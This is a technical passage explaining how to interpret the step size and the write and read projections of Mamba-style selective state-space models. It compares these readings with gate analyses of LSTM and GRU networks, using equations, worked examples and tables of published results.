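# Reading the step size and gating parameters of selective state-space models

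## What the step size and the projections do in a selective state-space layer

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one token at a time (a token may be a word, part of a word or a frame of video) and carries a fixed-size memory, the state, from each token to the next. At each step, it updates the state with the new token and computes an output from the updated state. It cannot go back to earlier tokens, so anything it will need later has to fit in the state. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps an entry for every earlier token and uses all of these entries at each step, so its memory grows with the length of the sequence.

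Selective state-space models are recurrent networks that update their state linearly, with one multiplication and one addition. The layer recomputes the coefficients of this update from each token. The best-known example is Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023). Earlier state-space models applied the same coefficients at every token, which made them fast to train, but they could not store one token and skip the next based on their content. In Mamba, three quantities depend on the token: a step size Δ, a write projection B and a read projection C.

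A researcher can record Δ while a model processes a text, plot it under the words, and interpret a peak as the model writing to its memory (or wiping it) and a trough as the model skipping a token. Researchers once read the gates of LSTM networks, an older recurrent design, in much the same way. Some of these readings follow from the layer's equations, and others follow only from a special case of those equations. The rest have to be tested by experiment, and it matters a good deal whether the experimenter changed the parameter and measured the effect on the output or only observed that the two were correlated.

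### The Mamba-1 update

Before the memory comes into play, a Mamba layer widens each token's vector. In the Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters the widened vector has 5,120 coordinates, or channels, and every channel has its own small state of 16 numbers, or modes. For a single channel the layer computes

Δ_t = softplus(z_t), where z_t is a linear projection of the token plus a learned bias

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

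y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

Here x_t is the channel's own value at token t, a single number, and h_t is the list of its 16 modes. A, B_t and C_t have 16 entries each. The second line works entry by entry, so it never mixes the modes. The third line multiplies each mode by its entry of C_t and adds the results. The function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) turns any number into a positive one. It is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to z when z is large.

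A holds one negative rate per mode, which is fixed after training and does not depend on the token. Danielle and Paulo point out in their code walkthrough, *ophiology or how the mamba architecture works*, that the program stores a free parameter and computes A as minus its exponential, so A is always negative. Δ is always positive, so the decay factor exp(ΔA) lies between 0 and 1. This factor is the fraction of a mode's old value that remains after the token is processed.

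Δ appears in both terms of the update. Raising it shrinks what remains of the old state and, all else equal, increases what enters from the current token. B_t sets which modes receive the token, how strongly and with what sign. C_t weights each mode's contribution to the output. D is a learned constant that passes the token directly to the output, bypassing the state, so a token can affect the output at its own position even if the layer stores nothing of it.

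All channels share B_t and C_t. At each token, a layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter model computes 16 numbers for writing and 16 for reading, which all 5,120 channels use. The step size and A differ from channel to channel. *MambaByte* (Wang, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) describes A, too, as identical across channels, but Gu and Dao's algorithm and the code both give each channel its own row of A. Gu and Dao first defined a single step size for the whole layer, reasoning that if a token should be ignored, every channel should ignore it. They then generalized this to a projection through a narrow bottleneck, which in the 370-million-parameter model reduces the token to 64 numbers and expands these into 2,048 step sizes. The bottleneck partly ties the channels' step sizes together, but they can still differ. The average of Δ over channels can therefore stay flat while one group of channels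 clears its state and another keeps its own.

The update is part of a larger block, which *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) writes out line by line. Two linear maps turn the block's input into the widened vector x and an output gate vector of the same width. A short convolution replaces each channel of x with a weighted sum of its values at the current token and the three before it, and the block applies the nonlinearity SiLU (z times the sigmoid of z) to the result. The layer then computes Δ, B and C from these convolved values and runs the recurrence. It multiplies the output channel by channel with the SiLU of the gate vector and maps the product back to the original width.

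Because of the convolution, a token's step size in Mamba-1 depends on a window of four tokens even in the first layer, and in deeper layers it also depends on whatever the layers below have mixed in. A peak in Δ at a word may therefore not be a response to that word. The output gate can also suppress a channel's output at a token, whatever the state contains. This gate acts on each position separately and cannot change what the state carries forward within the layer. Gu and Dao distinguish it from the selection mechanism, and they avoid the word "gating" for Δ, B and C because the word had come to refer to both.

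### What Mamba-2 changes

Dao and Gu's successor, Mamba-2, groups channels into heads of typically 64 or 128. All channels of a head share one step size, and A shrinks to a single number per head, so every mode in the head decays at the same rate. A layer with 5,120 channels and heads of 64 would have 80 step sizes per token where Mamba-1 has 5,120. In exchange for the simpler decay Mamba-2 affords a much larger state, again with 64 or 128 modes per channel as the usual choice. The update for a head has the same shape as before:

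h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t, with α_t = exp(Δ_t A) a single number

| | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step size Δ (from the token) | one per channel | one per head |
| Rate A (fixed after training) | one per channel and mode | one per head |
| Projections B and C (from the token) | one of each, common to all channels | one of each, common to all heads or to a group of heads |
| Modes per channel | 16 in the 2.8-billion model | usually 64 or 128 |
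| Where Δ comes from | the widened vector after the convolution | the block's input directly |

The last row removes one of the difficulties above, since the projection for Δ no longer takes its input from the layer's own convolution. The notation also differs between papers. Dao and Gu leave Δ out of the write term of the recurrence because their B already contains it, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote in *Mamba-3*. A plot of "B" may therefore include the step size in one codebase but not in another.

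### Why it is a step size

The name comes from control theory, where a state-space model describes a system that evolves in continuous time. For one mode with rate A the equation is

dh/dt = A h + B x

When A is negative, the state decays on its own, and the input x adds to it. Text has no continuous time, so the layer treats each token as an input that lasts for a duration Δ and computes the state at the end of that duration. This conversion is called discretization. In this picture, a token with a large Δ lasts long enough for the old state to decay and for the token's input to replace it, while a tiny Δ gives the token little time to change the state. Wang and colleagues make this time explicit by placing token k at time Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k.

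Gu and Dao give the formulas for one standard method, the zero-order hold, which keeps the input constant during the interval. Solving the equation under that assumption gives

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t-1) + [(exp(Δ_t A) − 1) / A] B_t x_t

The expression in square brackets, called the write gain here, comes from summing the input's contribution over the interval while accounting for the part that has decayed by the end. For negative A, it rises from 0 and levels off at 1/|A| as Δ grows, so a larger step size can increase a token's contribution to a mode only up to a limit.

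### The one-mode case and its gate

The best-known statement about Δ is Theorem 1 of Gu and Dao's paper, and its conditions deserve as much attention as its conclusion. Suppose that a channel has a single mode, with A = −1 and B = 1, that z_t is a linear projection of the token (bias included), and that Δ_t = softplus(z_t). Then under the zero-order hold the update becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t, with g_t = sigmoid(z_t)

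The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A classical gate in a recurrent network performs an update of this form, in which one number sets both how much old state to discard and how much new input to put in its place.

With A = −1, the decay factor is exp(−Δ_t). Since Δ_t = log(1 + e^(z_t)), this equals 1/(1 + e^(z_t)), which is 1 − sigmoid(z_t). Substituting A = −1 into the bracket above gives a write gain of (exp(−Δ_t) − 1)/(−1) = 1 − exp(−Δ_t), which is sigmoid(z_t). Since g_t = sigmoid(z_t), the decay factor is 1 − g_t and the write gain is g_t. Gu and Dao chose softplus for the step size with this result in mind. They regard discretization as the principled foundation of gates that earlier designers had found by rule of thumb.

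In a sequence of four tokens with Δ = 3, 0.05, 0.05 and 2, the layer writes the first token into the state with weight 1 − e^(−3) = 0.95. The next two tokens each multiply the state by e^(−0.05) = 0.951, which reduces the first token's weight to 0.86. The last token multiplies the state by e^(−2) = 0.135, which reduces the first token's weight to 0.12. The layer writes the last token with weight 0.86. The two middle tokens then have a combined weight of about 0.013, and the state from before the sequence has weight 0.006.

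These weights add up to 1. In the one-mode case the state is always a weighted average of the past inputs and the starting state, and Δ alone fixes the weights. The usual vocabulary is accurate here: the token at Δ = 3 is a strong write and nearly a complete reset, and the tokens at 0.05 leave the memory almost as it was. Gu and Dao describe Δ in these terms in general, with a large value resetting the state and focusing on the current input and a small one preserving the state and ignoring the input. They add that a model could use large step sizes to clear its memory at the boundary between two unrelated documents. (No finite Δ clears it completely. Dao and Gu, when they pack several texts into one sequence, simply set the decay factor to 0 at the boundary.)

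Applied papers often apply the one-mode result to models with many modes. For example, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Surgical Phase Recognition with Hierarchical Input Dependent State Space Models*, train a model to label the phases of gallbladder operations on video. They restate the case with one mode, A = −1 and B = 1, and derive the gate equation from it. Then they plot the Δ of their full model for two videos. Near a change of phase, Δ drops sharply and then rises steeply. They interpret the drop as the model disregarding the current frame in anticipation of the change, and the rise as the model resetting its state for the new phase.

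The equations support part of this reading. Because the model uses a single decay rate for all modes, as Mamba-2 does, a higher Δ at a frame means that less of the old state survives in every mode of that layer. Whether the layer disregards or attends to the frame also depends on B and the input, which both vary from frame to frame. It is also hard to tell from the plotted curves how much of the old state survives, because Wu and colleagues rescale Δ to zero mean and unit variance for some layers before plotting, and a rescaled value cannot go into exp(ΔA). The timing of the spike suggests a link to the recognition of a new phase, but the evidence is only correlational because they do not alter Δ at a transition to see whether the predicted phase changes.

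### The write term in the released code

Theorem 1 requires the zero-order hold stated in the Mamba paper, but the released code uses ΔB to write the input to the state, as in the update at the start of this section. Lahoti and colleagues, who include both of Mamba's original authors, confirm that Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 used this extra approximation and that it had no theoretical justification at the time.

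Danielle and Paulo explain why using Δ as the write gain seemed acceptable. If ΔA is small, exp(ΔA) is close to 1 + ΔA, so the bracket in the exact formula reduces to Δ, and using Δ avoids a division by ΔA. Lahoti and colleagues later supplied a derivation. The exact write gain is an integral over the token's interval, in which earlier input counts for less because more of it has leaked away. Replacing the integrand with its value at the end of the interval, where nothing has leaked yet, gives Δ. They call this method exponential-Euler and put its single-step error at order Δ².

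For small steps, the exact and implemented gains are nearly equal. With A = −1, they are 0.049 and 0.05 at Δ = 0.05, but 0.95 and 3 at Δ = 3, because the exact gain has an upper limit and the implemented one keeps growing with Δ. With the implemented gain, the first token in the worked example enters with weight 3, which falls to 2.71 after the two quiet tokens and to 0.37 after the token at Δ = 2. That later token enters with weight 2. The state is therefore no longer an average, and the weight of 0.37 can't be read as the first token's share of it.

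This doesn't make the trained models faulty, since they were trained with the implemented rule and their other weights adapted to it. Within one channel, a larger Δ still goes with a larger write gain, so Δ can be used to compare gains, but it doesn't give the new token's share of the state. For example, the theorem implies that the new token makes up 95% of the state at Δ = 3, which is false for the code. A reset in a released model is also a large write unless B or x is small, because the gain keeps growing as the reset becomes more thorough.

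Mamba-3 moves further from the gate picture. Its update has a third term, which writes the previous token a second time:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A_t) h_(t-1) + (1 − λ_t) Δ_t exp(Δ_t A_t) B_(t-1) x_(t-1) + λ_t Δ_t B_t x_t

The layer computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from each token. When λ_t = 1, the update reduces to the Mamba-2 rule. When λ_t is smaller, part of what the layer stores of a token depends on the next token's step size, so someone who plots Δ without λ will misjudge how much the layer stores of both tokens.

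### One step size, many decay rates

The theorem has one mode with A = −1. A Mamba-1 channel starts training with 16 modes, whose rates run from −1 to −16 and which all share a single Δ. At Δ = 0.05, the mode with A = −1 keeps 95% of its value over one token, but the mode with A = −16 keeps only 45%.

| Δ | Share kept, A = −1 | Share kept, A = −16 | Exact write gain, A = −1 | Exact write gain, A = −16 | Implemented write gain, any A |
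|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | about 0 | 0.86 | 0.063 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.95 | 0.063 | 3 |

A step size of 0.19 leaves about 5% of the state in the mode at −16, and a step size of 3 leaves about the same share in the mode at −1. "Reset" therefore describes a token's effect on a particular mode. At Δ = 0.3, the slowest mode (−1) keeps 74% of its state and the fastest (−16) keeps less than 1%, so whether the token counts as a reset depends on which mode held the information.

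Gu and Dao initialize the bias so that Δ starts between 0.001 and 0.1. If Δ stays at 0.001, a value written to the mode at −1 takes about 690 tokens to lose half its size. With Δ at 0.1, a value in the mode at −16 loses four fifths of its size after one token. Training changes both the rates and the step sizes, so anyone interpreting a trained model has to look up its A rather than assume the initial pattern.

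The same point applies to comparisons between channels. Δ affects retention only through the product ΔA, so a mode with Δ = 0.05 and A = −16 decays at the same rate as one with Δ = 0.8 and A = −1. A channel with small step sizes therefore does not necessarily have a long memory. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) looks for ways to make Mamba work on inputs longer than those seen in training. It finds that either A or Δ can control how the state behaves as the input grows, and argues that adjusting A is better justified. Gu and Dao had left A independent of the token because it acts only through ΔA, and guessed that a token-dependent A would perform about as well. Lahoti and colleagues tried it and found similar performance.

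### The size of a write depends on B and x

Even with the right formula and the right A, Δ gives only the gain of a write. The layer adds Δ_t B_t x_t to a mode, and B_t and x_t also depend on the token. At A = −1, a token with Δ = 3 and a product B_t x_t of 0.01 removes 95% of the mode's old value and adds 0.03, so it resets the mode and writes almost nothing. A token with Δ = 0.05 and a product of 10 keeps 95% of the old value and adds 0.5, which is a substantial write at a step size that the one-mode reading would classify as "ignore".

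The design allows both of these things, but how often trained models do either is an empirical question. Gu and Dao made B depend on the token to control what enters the state more finely than Δ can. Because x differs between channels and B does not, the same token can add a lot to one channel's state and almost nothing to its neighbour's, even when their step sizes are equal.

### The weight of one token in a later output

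All of these effects fit into one expression. Start from an empty state and apply the update repeatedly. After the first token the state is Δ_1 B_1 x_1. The second token multiplies this by exp(Δ_2 A) and adds Δ_2 B_2 x_2. The third multiplies both parts by exp(Δ_3 A), so that the first token's part has now passed through exp(Δ_2 A) exp(Δ_3 A) = exp(A(Δ_2 + Δ_3)). Products of exponentials turn into the exponential of a sum, and that is why the running total of Δ matters. Write S for the accumulated step size from token j to token t, that is Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_t. Token j then reaches the output at token t with weight

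C_t exp(A S) Δ_j B_j

summed over the modes, and the channel's output is the sum of these weights times x_j over all tokens up to t, plus D x_t. *Visual Mamba* (2024), a survey of vision models, gives the same unrolled sum in its account of Mamba-2. The factor Δ_j B_j is the write factor, exp(A S) the retention factor and C_t the read factor.

S begins with the token after j, so how long the layer keeps a token depends on later step sizes, not on the token's own. The token's own step size affects how strongly the layer writes that token and how much of everything earlier survives. Raising Δ at a single token in a trained model therefore both strengthens the write and erases more of the older memory. If the output changes, further work is needed to find out which of these effects caused it.

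Token j can influence where its content goes. In Mamba-1, B_j can direct that content into slow or fast modes, so B also affects retention, and a plot of Δ will not show this effect. In Mamba-2, all modes within a head decay together, so B_j cannot affect retention this way. Token j's weight in the output at token t then factors into exp(A S) times Δ_j times the dot product of C_t and B_j. The first factor depends on S, the step size accumulated since token j. The last measures how well the later token's read projection matches the earlier token's write projection, much as a query matches a key in a Transformer's attention.

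In Mamba-1 no such separation is possible, because each mode has its own retention factor and the entries of B and C can be negative. Suppose two modes have rates −1 and −16, and the products of their B and C entries are +1 and −1. Immediately after the write, the two contributions cancel and the token has no weight in the output. The fast mode then decays more quickly than the slow one, so the weight (leaving out the common factor Δ_j) rises to 0.50 when the accumulated step size reaches 0.05 and is 0.78 at 0.2, before falling to 0.37 by 1. The token's weight in the output rises at first even though its memory is decaying in both modes. Determining a token's influence on the channel's output therefore requires knowing what all the modes contribute, as well as their retention factors.

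Wu and colleagues also compute these full weights for the last layer of their surgical model, rescaling each row to run from 0 to 1. In one operation, time step 198, when a hook-shaped instrument first comes into view, has a high weight in the output at step 300. These weights are better evidence about that layer than the Δ curves, because they are the coefficients the layer applies and include B and C. They must still be multiplied by the inputs to give contributions, and the result then passes through the output gate and the rest of the network. Wu and colleagues did not remove the frame at step 198 to see whether the prediction changed.

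Researchers can also use gradient attribution to study the layer without examining its parameters individually. This method scores each input by the derivative of an output with respect to that input, or by a quantity built from such derivatives. For a single channel, the derivative of y_t with respect to an earlier x_j is exactly the unrolled weight when Δ, B and C are held fixed. It gains further terms when they are allowed to vary with x_j. Like any derivative, it describes only small changes.

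## Gate readings in LSTM and GRU networks

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, was the usual model for text for several years before the Transformer. It controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Some researchers who plotted these numbers under sentences then ran experiments to test what the plots seemed to show.

### The LSTM and GRU equations

An LSTM layer carries two vectors from token to token, a memory c and an output h. For each token x_t it computes

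f_t = sigmoid(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f)

i_t = sigmoid(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i)

o_t = sigmoid(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o)

c̃_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_(t-1) + b_c)

c_t = f_t c_(t-1) + i_t c̃_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

The last two lines work entry by entry, and each entry of c is one memory cell with its own three gates. The forget gate f multiplies the cell's old value, so the cell keeps all of that value when f is 1 and none of it when f is 0. The input gate i scales the new content c̃, and the output gate o scales what leaves the cell. Since h_t also enters the first four lines at the next token, the output gate can affect what the same layer stores later, which a Mamba block's output gate cannot do.

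The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, came out in 2014 as a simpler alternative. It has one vector h and two gates:

r_t = sigmoid(W_r x_t + U_r h_(t-1) + b_r)

u_t = sigmoid(W_u x_t + U_u h_(t-1) + b_u)

h̃_t = tanh(W x_t + U (r_t h_(t-1)) + b)

h_t = u_t h_(t-1) + (1 − u_t) h̃_t

The update gate u sets how much of the old state remains and how much new content replaces it. The reset gate r only controls how much the old state contributes to the new content h̃_t. When r_t = 0, the old state contributes nothing to h̃_t, but it stays in memory if u_t is close to 1. A reset in the sense used for Mamba requires u_t close to 0.

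### Counting saturated gates

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs, GRUs and ungated recurrent networks to predict the next character of a text. The two texts were *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and Linux source code (6.2 million characters). The networks had one to three layers, and the largest LSTM layers had 512 cells.

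Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate came close to its limits on test text. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9, and plotted each gate by the fraction of time it spent in each state. Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, so their cells kept adding new content to a value that hardly decayed. No forget gate was left-saturated throughout, so no cell worked in a purely feed-forward way, with its memory wiped at each character. No output gate was always open or always shut. In every model, the first-layer gates mostly stayed between the two thresholds, and Karpathy and colleagues could not explain why.

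In the first layer of their GRU, the update gates almost never reached the value at which a unit keeps its whole old state. They took this as a sign that the layer hardly uses its previous state. This statistic alone seems insufficient to support that inference, because a gate at 0.5 is unsaturated and still keeps half of the state.

In the paper's best-known result, Karpathy and colleagues found individual cells that track recognizable features of the text. They colored each character by the value of tanh(c) for one cell at a time. One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly until the next newline, so it tracked the position in the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or in the parenthesis after an "if", and one cell's value grew with the indentation of the code. The quote cell stayed on across a quotation of about 230 characters, although training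 had backpropagated errors through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells form on short quotations and then generalize to longer ones.

These correlational readings are of the memory's content rather than its gates. Karpathy and colleagues did not switch off the quote cell to see whether the network would then fail to close its quotations.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, applied the same statistic to a much smaller model. Their GRU had 15 units and was trained to read arithmetic expressions such as ( 5 − ( 2 + 3 ) ) one symbol at a time, including the brackets, and give the result. They write the update gate as above, so a high value means the unit keeps its state. Karpathy and colleagues swap u and 1 − u, so the same plot means the opposite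 in their paper.

Most of the 15 update gates saturated at only one end of the range. Some units acted as memory a substantial part of the time, and a few did so more often as the expressions grew longer. Several reset gates were left-saturated for long stretches. Hupkes and colleagues found these results hard to interpret. A gate plot covers one unit at a time, so it misses a quantity that the network spreads over several units, and it is hard to interpret when one unit carries several quantities. Inspecting thousands of examples by eye is also impractical.

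They therefore tested for two strategies the network might be using. The recursive strategy finishes each bracket separately and stores intermediate results, while the cumulative strategy keeps a running total and tracks whether to add or subtract. After the "3" in ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), the recursive strategy holds −1 and the cumulative one holds 6. They trained a diagnostic classifier, here a linear model, to predict such values from the hidden state. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and at 0.52 with the recursive ones, although the fit was poor for expressions that nest to the right.

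Extracting the running total with a classifier doesn't prove that the network uses it. Hupkes and colleagues also caution that a gate affects the output only after a multiplication and a nonlinearity, so a linear classifier may be too weak to diagnose it, while a stronger classifier may find features that the network never uses.

### From gate values to a length of memory

Cells whose forget gates count as right-saturated under the 0.9 threshold can retain their values for very different lengths of time. A cell loses half of its value within seven tokens if its forget gate stays at 0.9, but takes almost 700 tokens to do so if the gate stays at 0.999.

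Ohno, Kanai and Ida (2022), in *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks*, show how to convert gate values into a time scale. Suppose that nothing new enters a cell between tokens s and t. Its value at t is then its value at s times the product f_(s+1) f_(s+2) … f_t. If f̄ is the geometric mean of these gates, the product equals f̄^(t−s), and the value shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72) every

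T = −1 / log f̄

tokens. The geometric mean matters because one gate near 0 destroys the memory however high the others are, and an ordinary average would hide that.

| Average forget gate f̄ | Time constant T, in tokens | Share left after 100 tokens | Slope of the sigmoid at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | about 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.00003 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 0.37 | 0.0099 |
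| 0.999 | 999.5 | 0.90 | 0.0010 |

A cell that receives nothing during the 230 characters of the long quotation needs an average forget gate of 0.997 to keep half of its value.

The time constant of a Mamba mode is 1 divided by the product of |A| and the average Δ. An ordinary average is correct here because step sizes add over time, whereas forget gates multiply. Long memory corresponds to high forget gate values in an LSTM but to low step sizes in Mamba.

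The last column of the table explains why LSTMs have trouble learning long memories. Gradient training moves a gate in proportion to the slope of its sigmoid, and that slope is almost zero near 1, where the time scales are long. For a simplified problem with a single gate, Ohno and colleagues prove that a gate function that approaches 1 faster also learns long time scales faster. It needs a smaller change of input for the same change near 1, which outweighs its smaller slope. The gate's distance from 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/τ with the sigmoid, where τ is training time, but only in proportion to 1/τ^(1/3) with the slower softsign function. Their "fast gate" applies the sigmoid to the hyperbolic sine of the input, so it approaches 1 even faster than the sigmoid. A trained network may therefore lack forget gates near 1 because they are hard to train, even if long memory would help with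 the task.

### The memory as a weighted sum

A product of forget gates gives the retention of whatever is in the cell. Adding the input gate gives the weight of each token's content. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, unroll the memory update and obtain

c_t = sum over j of w_j c̃_j, with w_j = i_j f_(j+1) f_(j+2) … f_t

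In an LSTM, the content from token j is multiplied by its input gate and then by every later forget gate up to step t. The product of these gates is the token's weight, which is separate for each cell and cannot rise as t grows, because no gate exceeds 1. The weights need not add up to 1, and in a cell that keeps both gates open they can add up to the length of the sequence. In a GRU, a single update gate sets both how much of the old state is kept and how much new content is written, so the weights form a true average.

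To find out how much of an LSTM's ability comes from these weights, Levy and colleagues removed parts of the design and retrained the network each time. They measured perplexity on newspaper text, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better:

| Variant | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| New content c̃ is a linear function of the token only | 80.5 | 76.0 |
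| As above, without the output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| Content and gates both depend on the token only | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| No gates or memory cell | 140.9 | 126.1 |

The model performs very poorly without its gates, but removing h_(t-1) from the content does not hurt performance here. Results were broadly the same for question answering, parsing and translation. These changes to the design show that gated sums are enough for most of this performance. They don't show how much each component contributes in a full LSTM, because each variant learned its own weights from scratch.

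In the full LSTM the formula still holds exactly, but c̃_j depends on h_(j-1) as well as x_j. A large w_10 means that much of the content written at token 10 survives, and some of that content may have come from token 4. The weights can be attributed to individual tokens only in variants where c̃_j depends on x_j alone.

### Two cells that carry number

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) gives the most complete account of what particular gates do. It examines an existing language model trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units. In a sentence such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the model has to carry the singular number of "boy" past the plural "cars" to choose the right verb form.

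Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb. Two units had the largest effects. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between subject and verb fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, roughly chance. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Each unit mattered only for subjects of that number, and neither mattered in simple sentences, where a group of other units carries the number of the most recent noun.

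Lakretz and colleagues examined the gates of the two units only after that. When the subject has the number a unit tracks, the unit's input gate opens and its forget gate drops, so the cell clears its old value and stores the new one. From then until the verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, which keeps the noun in between from overwriting the stored number. The one exception is that the input gate stays slightly open for a token after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

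They also traced the control of these gates to a third unit, 1150. It stays active from the subject to the verb, even across embedded clauses with their own verbs, and drops right after. Its connections to both number units' forget gates are strongly positive, and its connections to their input gates are strongly negative, far outside the spread of the network's other connections. While active, it therefore pushes the number units toward keeping their values and against writing new ones.

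The parts of this account rest on different kinds of evidence. Switching off the number units shows that the model needs them. Lakretz and colleagues also switched off the group of units that track syntax, including unit 1150, and performance dropped on most of the sentences with an intervening noun. The gate curves are averages of observed values, and the connection weights show which direction unit 1150 pushes. Lakretz and colleagues did not hold one forget gate open or shut while leaving the rest of its unit alone, which would have tested the gate reading directly.

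### Why a gate resembles a step size

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derive gates from the requirement that a family of recurrent networks handle a sequence equally well when it is sped up or slowed down. Ungated networks fail this requirement, since inserting a few blanks between input symbols can make an easy task impossible for them to learn.

They start from a network in continuous time,

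dh/dt = tanh(W x + U h + b) − h

and play its input at a variable speed. If τ(t) is the point that the original sequence has reached at time t, then both terms on the right acquire the factor dτ/dt, the speed at which the sequence is running. The network does not know this speed in advance, so it has to estimate it from the input with a learned function g. Taking one step of length 1 then gives

h_(t+1) = g_t tanh(W x_t + U h_t + b) + (1 − g_t) h_t

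which is a gated network with its input and forget gates tied together. The speed is positive because time does not run backwards. It also has to stay below about 1, since otherwise the data change faster than the network takes steps and the approximation breaks down. A sigmoid satisfies both conditions. The network keeps information for about 1/g_t tokens, which agrees with the time constant above when g is small. Giving each unit its own g yields something very close to the GRU. The separate forget and input gates of the LSTM do not follow from the argument.

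The upper limit on g comes from approximating the solution with a single crude step. Solving the equation exactly, with speed and new content held constant during the step, removes the limit. If g is renamed Δ, the result matches the one-mode case of Mamba described earlier, except for the content. Gu and Dao cite Tallec and Ollivier for this connection.

The time-scale reading also led to a way to initialize LSTMs. For a cell that should remember for about T steps, Tallec and Ollivier aim for a forget gate near 1 − 1/T and an input gate near 1/T. They set each cell's forget bias to the logarithm of a random number between 1 and T_max − 1, where T_max is the longest dependency expected in the data, and its input bias to the negative of that value. This "chrono initialization" clearly beat standard initialization on artificial tasks with delays of hundreds or thousands of steps, but helped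 little or not at all on text where short dependencies dominate. Mamba's initial step sizes have much the same effect, giving a mode with A = −1 a memory of 10 to 1,000 tokens.

Choosing a bias before training intervenes on what the network can learn, but it doesn't show what a gate does after training. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) infers that if a new signal is the old one at a different constant speed, rescaling the gates should be enough to transfer the model, which could be tested on a trained network. The thesis *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) examines this kind of adjustment after training, which the work on initialization had not addressed.

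### How Mamba's parameters differ from LSTM gates

An LSTM computes its gates from the current token and h_(t-1), the layer's output at the previous token, so its forget gate can take different values at the same word depending on the earlier text. Mamba computes Δ, B and C without using the layer's state. In the first layer of a Mamba-1 model, the convolution covers four tokens, so the same four tokens always give the same Δ, whatever came before them.

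Δ can receive further context only from lower layers, and this delay matters in the phone-book experiments described later. The circuit that Lakretz and colleagues found could not exist inside one Mamba layer, because one of its three units sets the gates of the other two, and all three are in the LSTM's second layer. In Mamba, a lower layer would have to track the syntax and a higher one store the grammatical number. Levy and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much this restriction hurts performance. With linear content throughout, making the gates depend on the token alone raised perplexity from 76.0 to 82.9 in the large network and from 80.5 to 83.3 in the medium one. Those networks had only a few layers to make up for the loss, so the effect may well be smaller in a deep Mamba.

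An LSTM controls forgetting and writing with separate gates, f and i. A cell can keep its old value and add to it at full strength (f and i both near 1), or clear itself and store nothing (both near 0). In Mamba, Δ controls both, although a layer can still clear a mode without writing much to it if B or x is small. A researcher can therefore read the scale of an LSTM cell's write from a single number, the input gate, but in Mamba has to look at Δ, B and x together.

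Unlike LSTM and GRU gates, Δ also has no upper limit, so the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 make no sense for it. They can be applied to the decay factor exp(ΔA), which lies between 0 and 1, but then whether a value counts as saturated depends on the mode. At Δ = 0.2, a mode with A = −1 keeps 82% of its value and counts as unsaturated, while a mode with A = −16 keeps 4% and counts as left-saturated. A saturation plot for Mamba-1 would need a point for each mode of each channel, and it would describe only forgetting.

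Mamba's unrolled weights from the previous section are easier to interpret than the corresponding weights in an LSTM because they apply to the layer's own inputs x_j, which the state does not mix with earlier inputs. The LSTM weights apply to contents that already mix several tokens, and a tanh follows the sum. Even in Mamba, the weights are exact only for one layer and for the parameter values observed on the given text.

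This simplicity limits what the layer can compute. One example is parity, the task of tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones. The memory has to flip at each 1, but a decay factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink a value, not change its sign. Lahoti and colleagues point out that a one-layer LSTM can solve the task, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing in their tests.

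### Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-3

Two later designs change what a researcher can conclude from these numbers. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, object that Mamba-2 can only forget everything in a head at the same rate. If the model wants to drop one item, it has to weaken all of them. Their Gated DeltaNet, which developers have since built into large language models alongside attention layers, stores a matrix M and updates it by

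M_t = α_t M_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The key k_t corresponds to Mamba's write projection and the value v_t to its input. The layer computes the decay α_t and the write strength β_t as two separate numbers between 0 and 1, so forgetting and writing again have separate controls, as in the LSTM.

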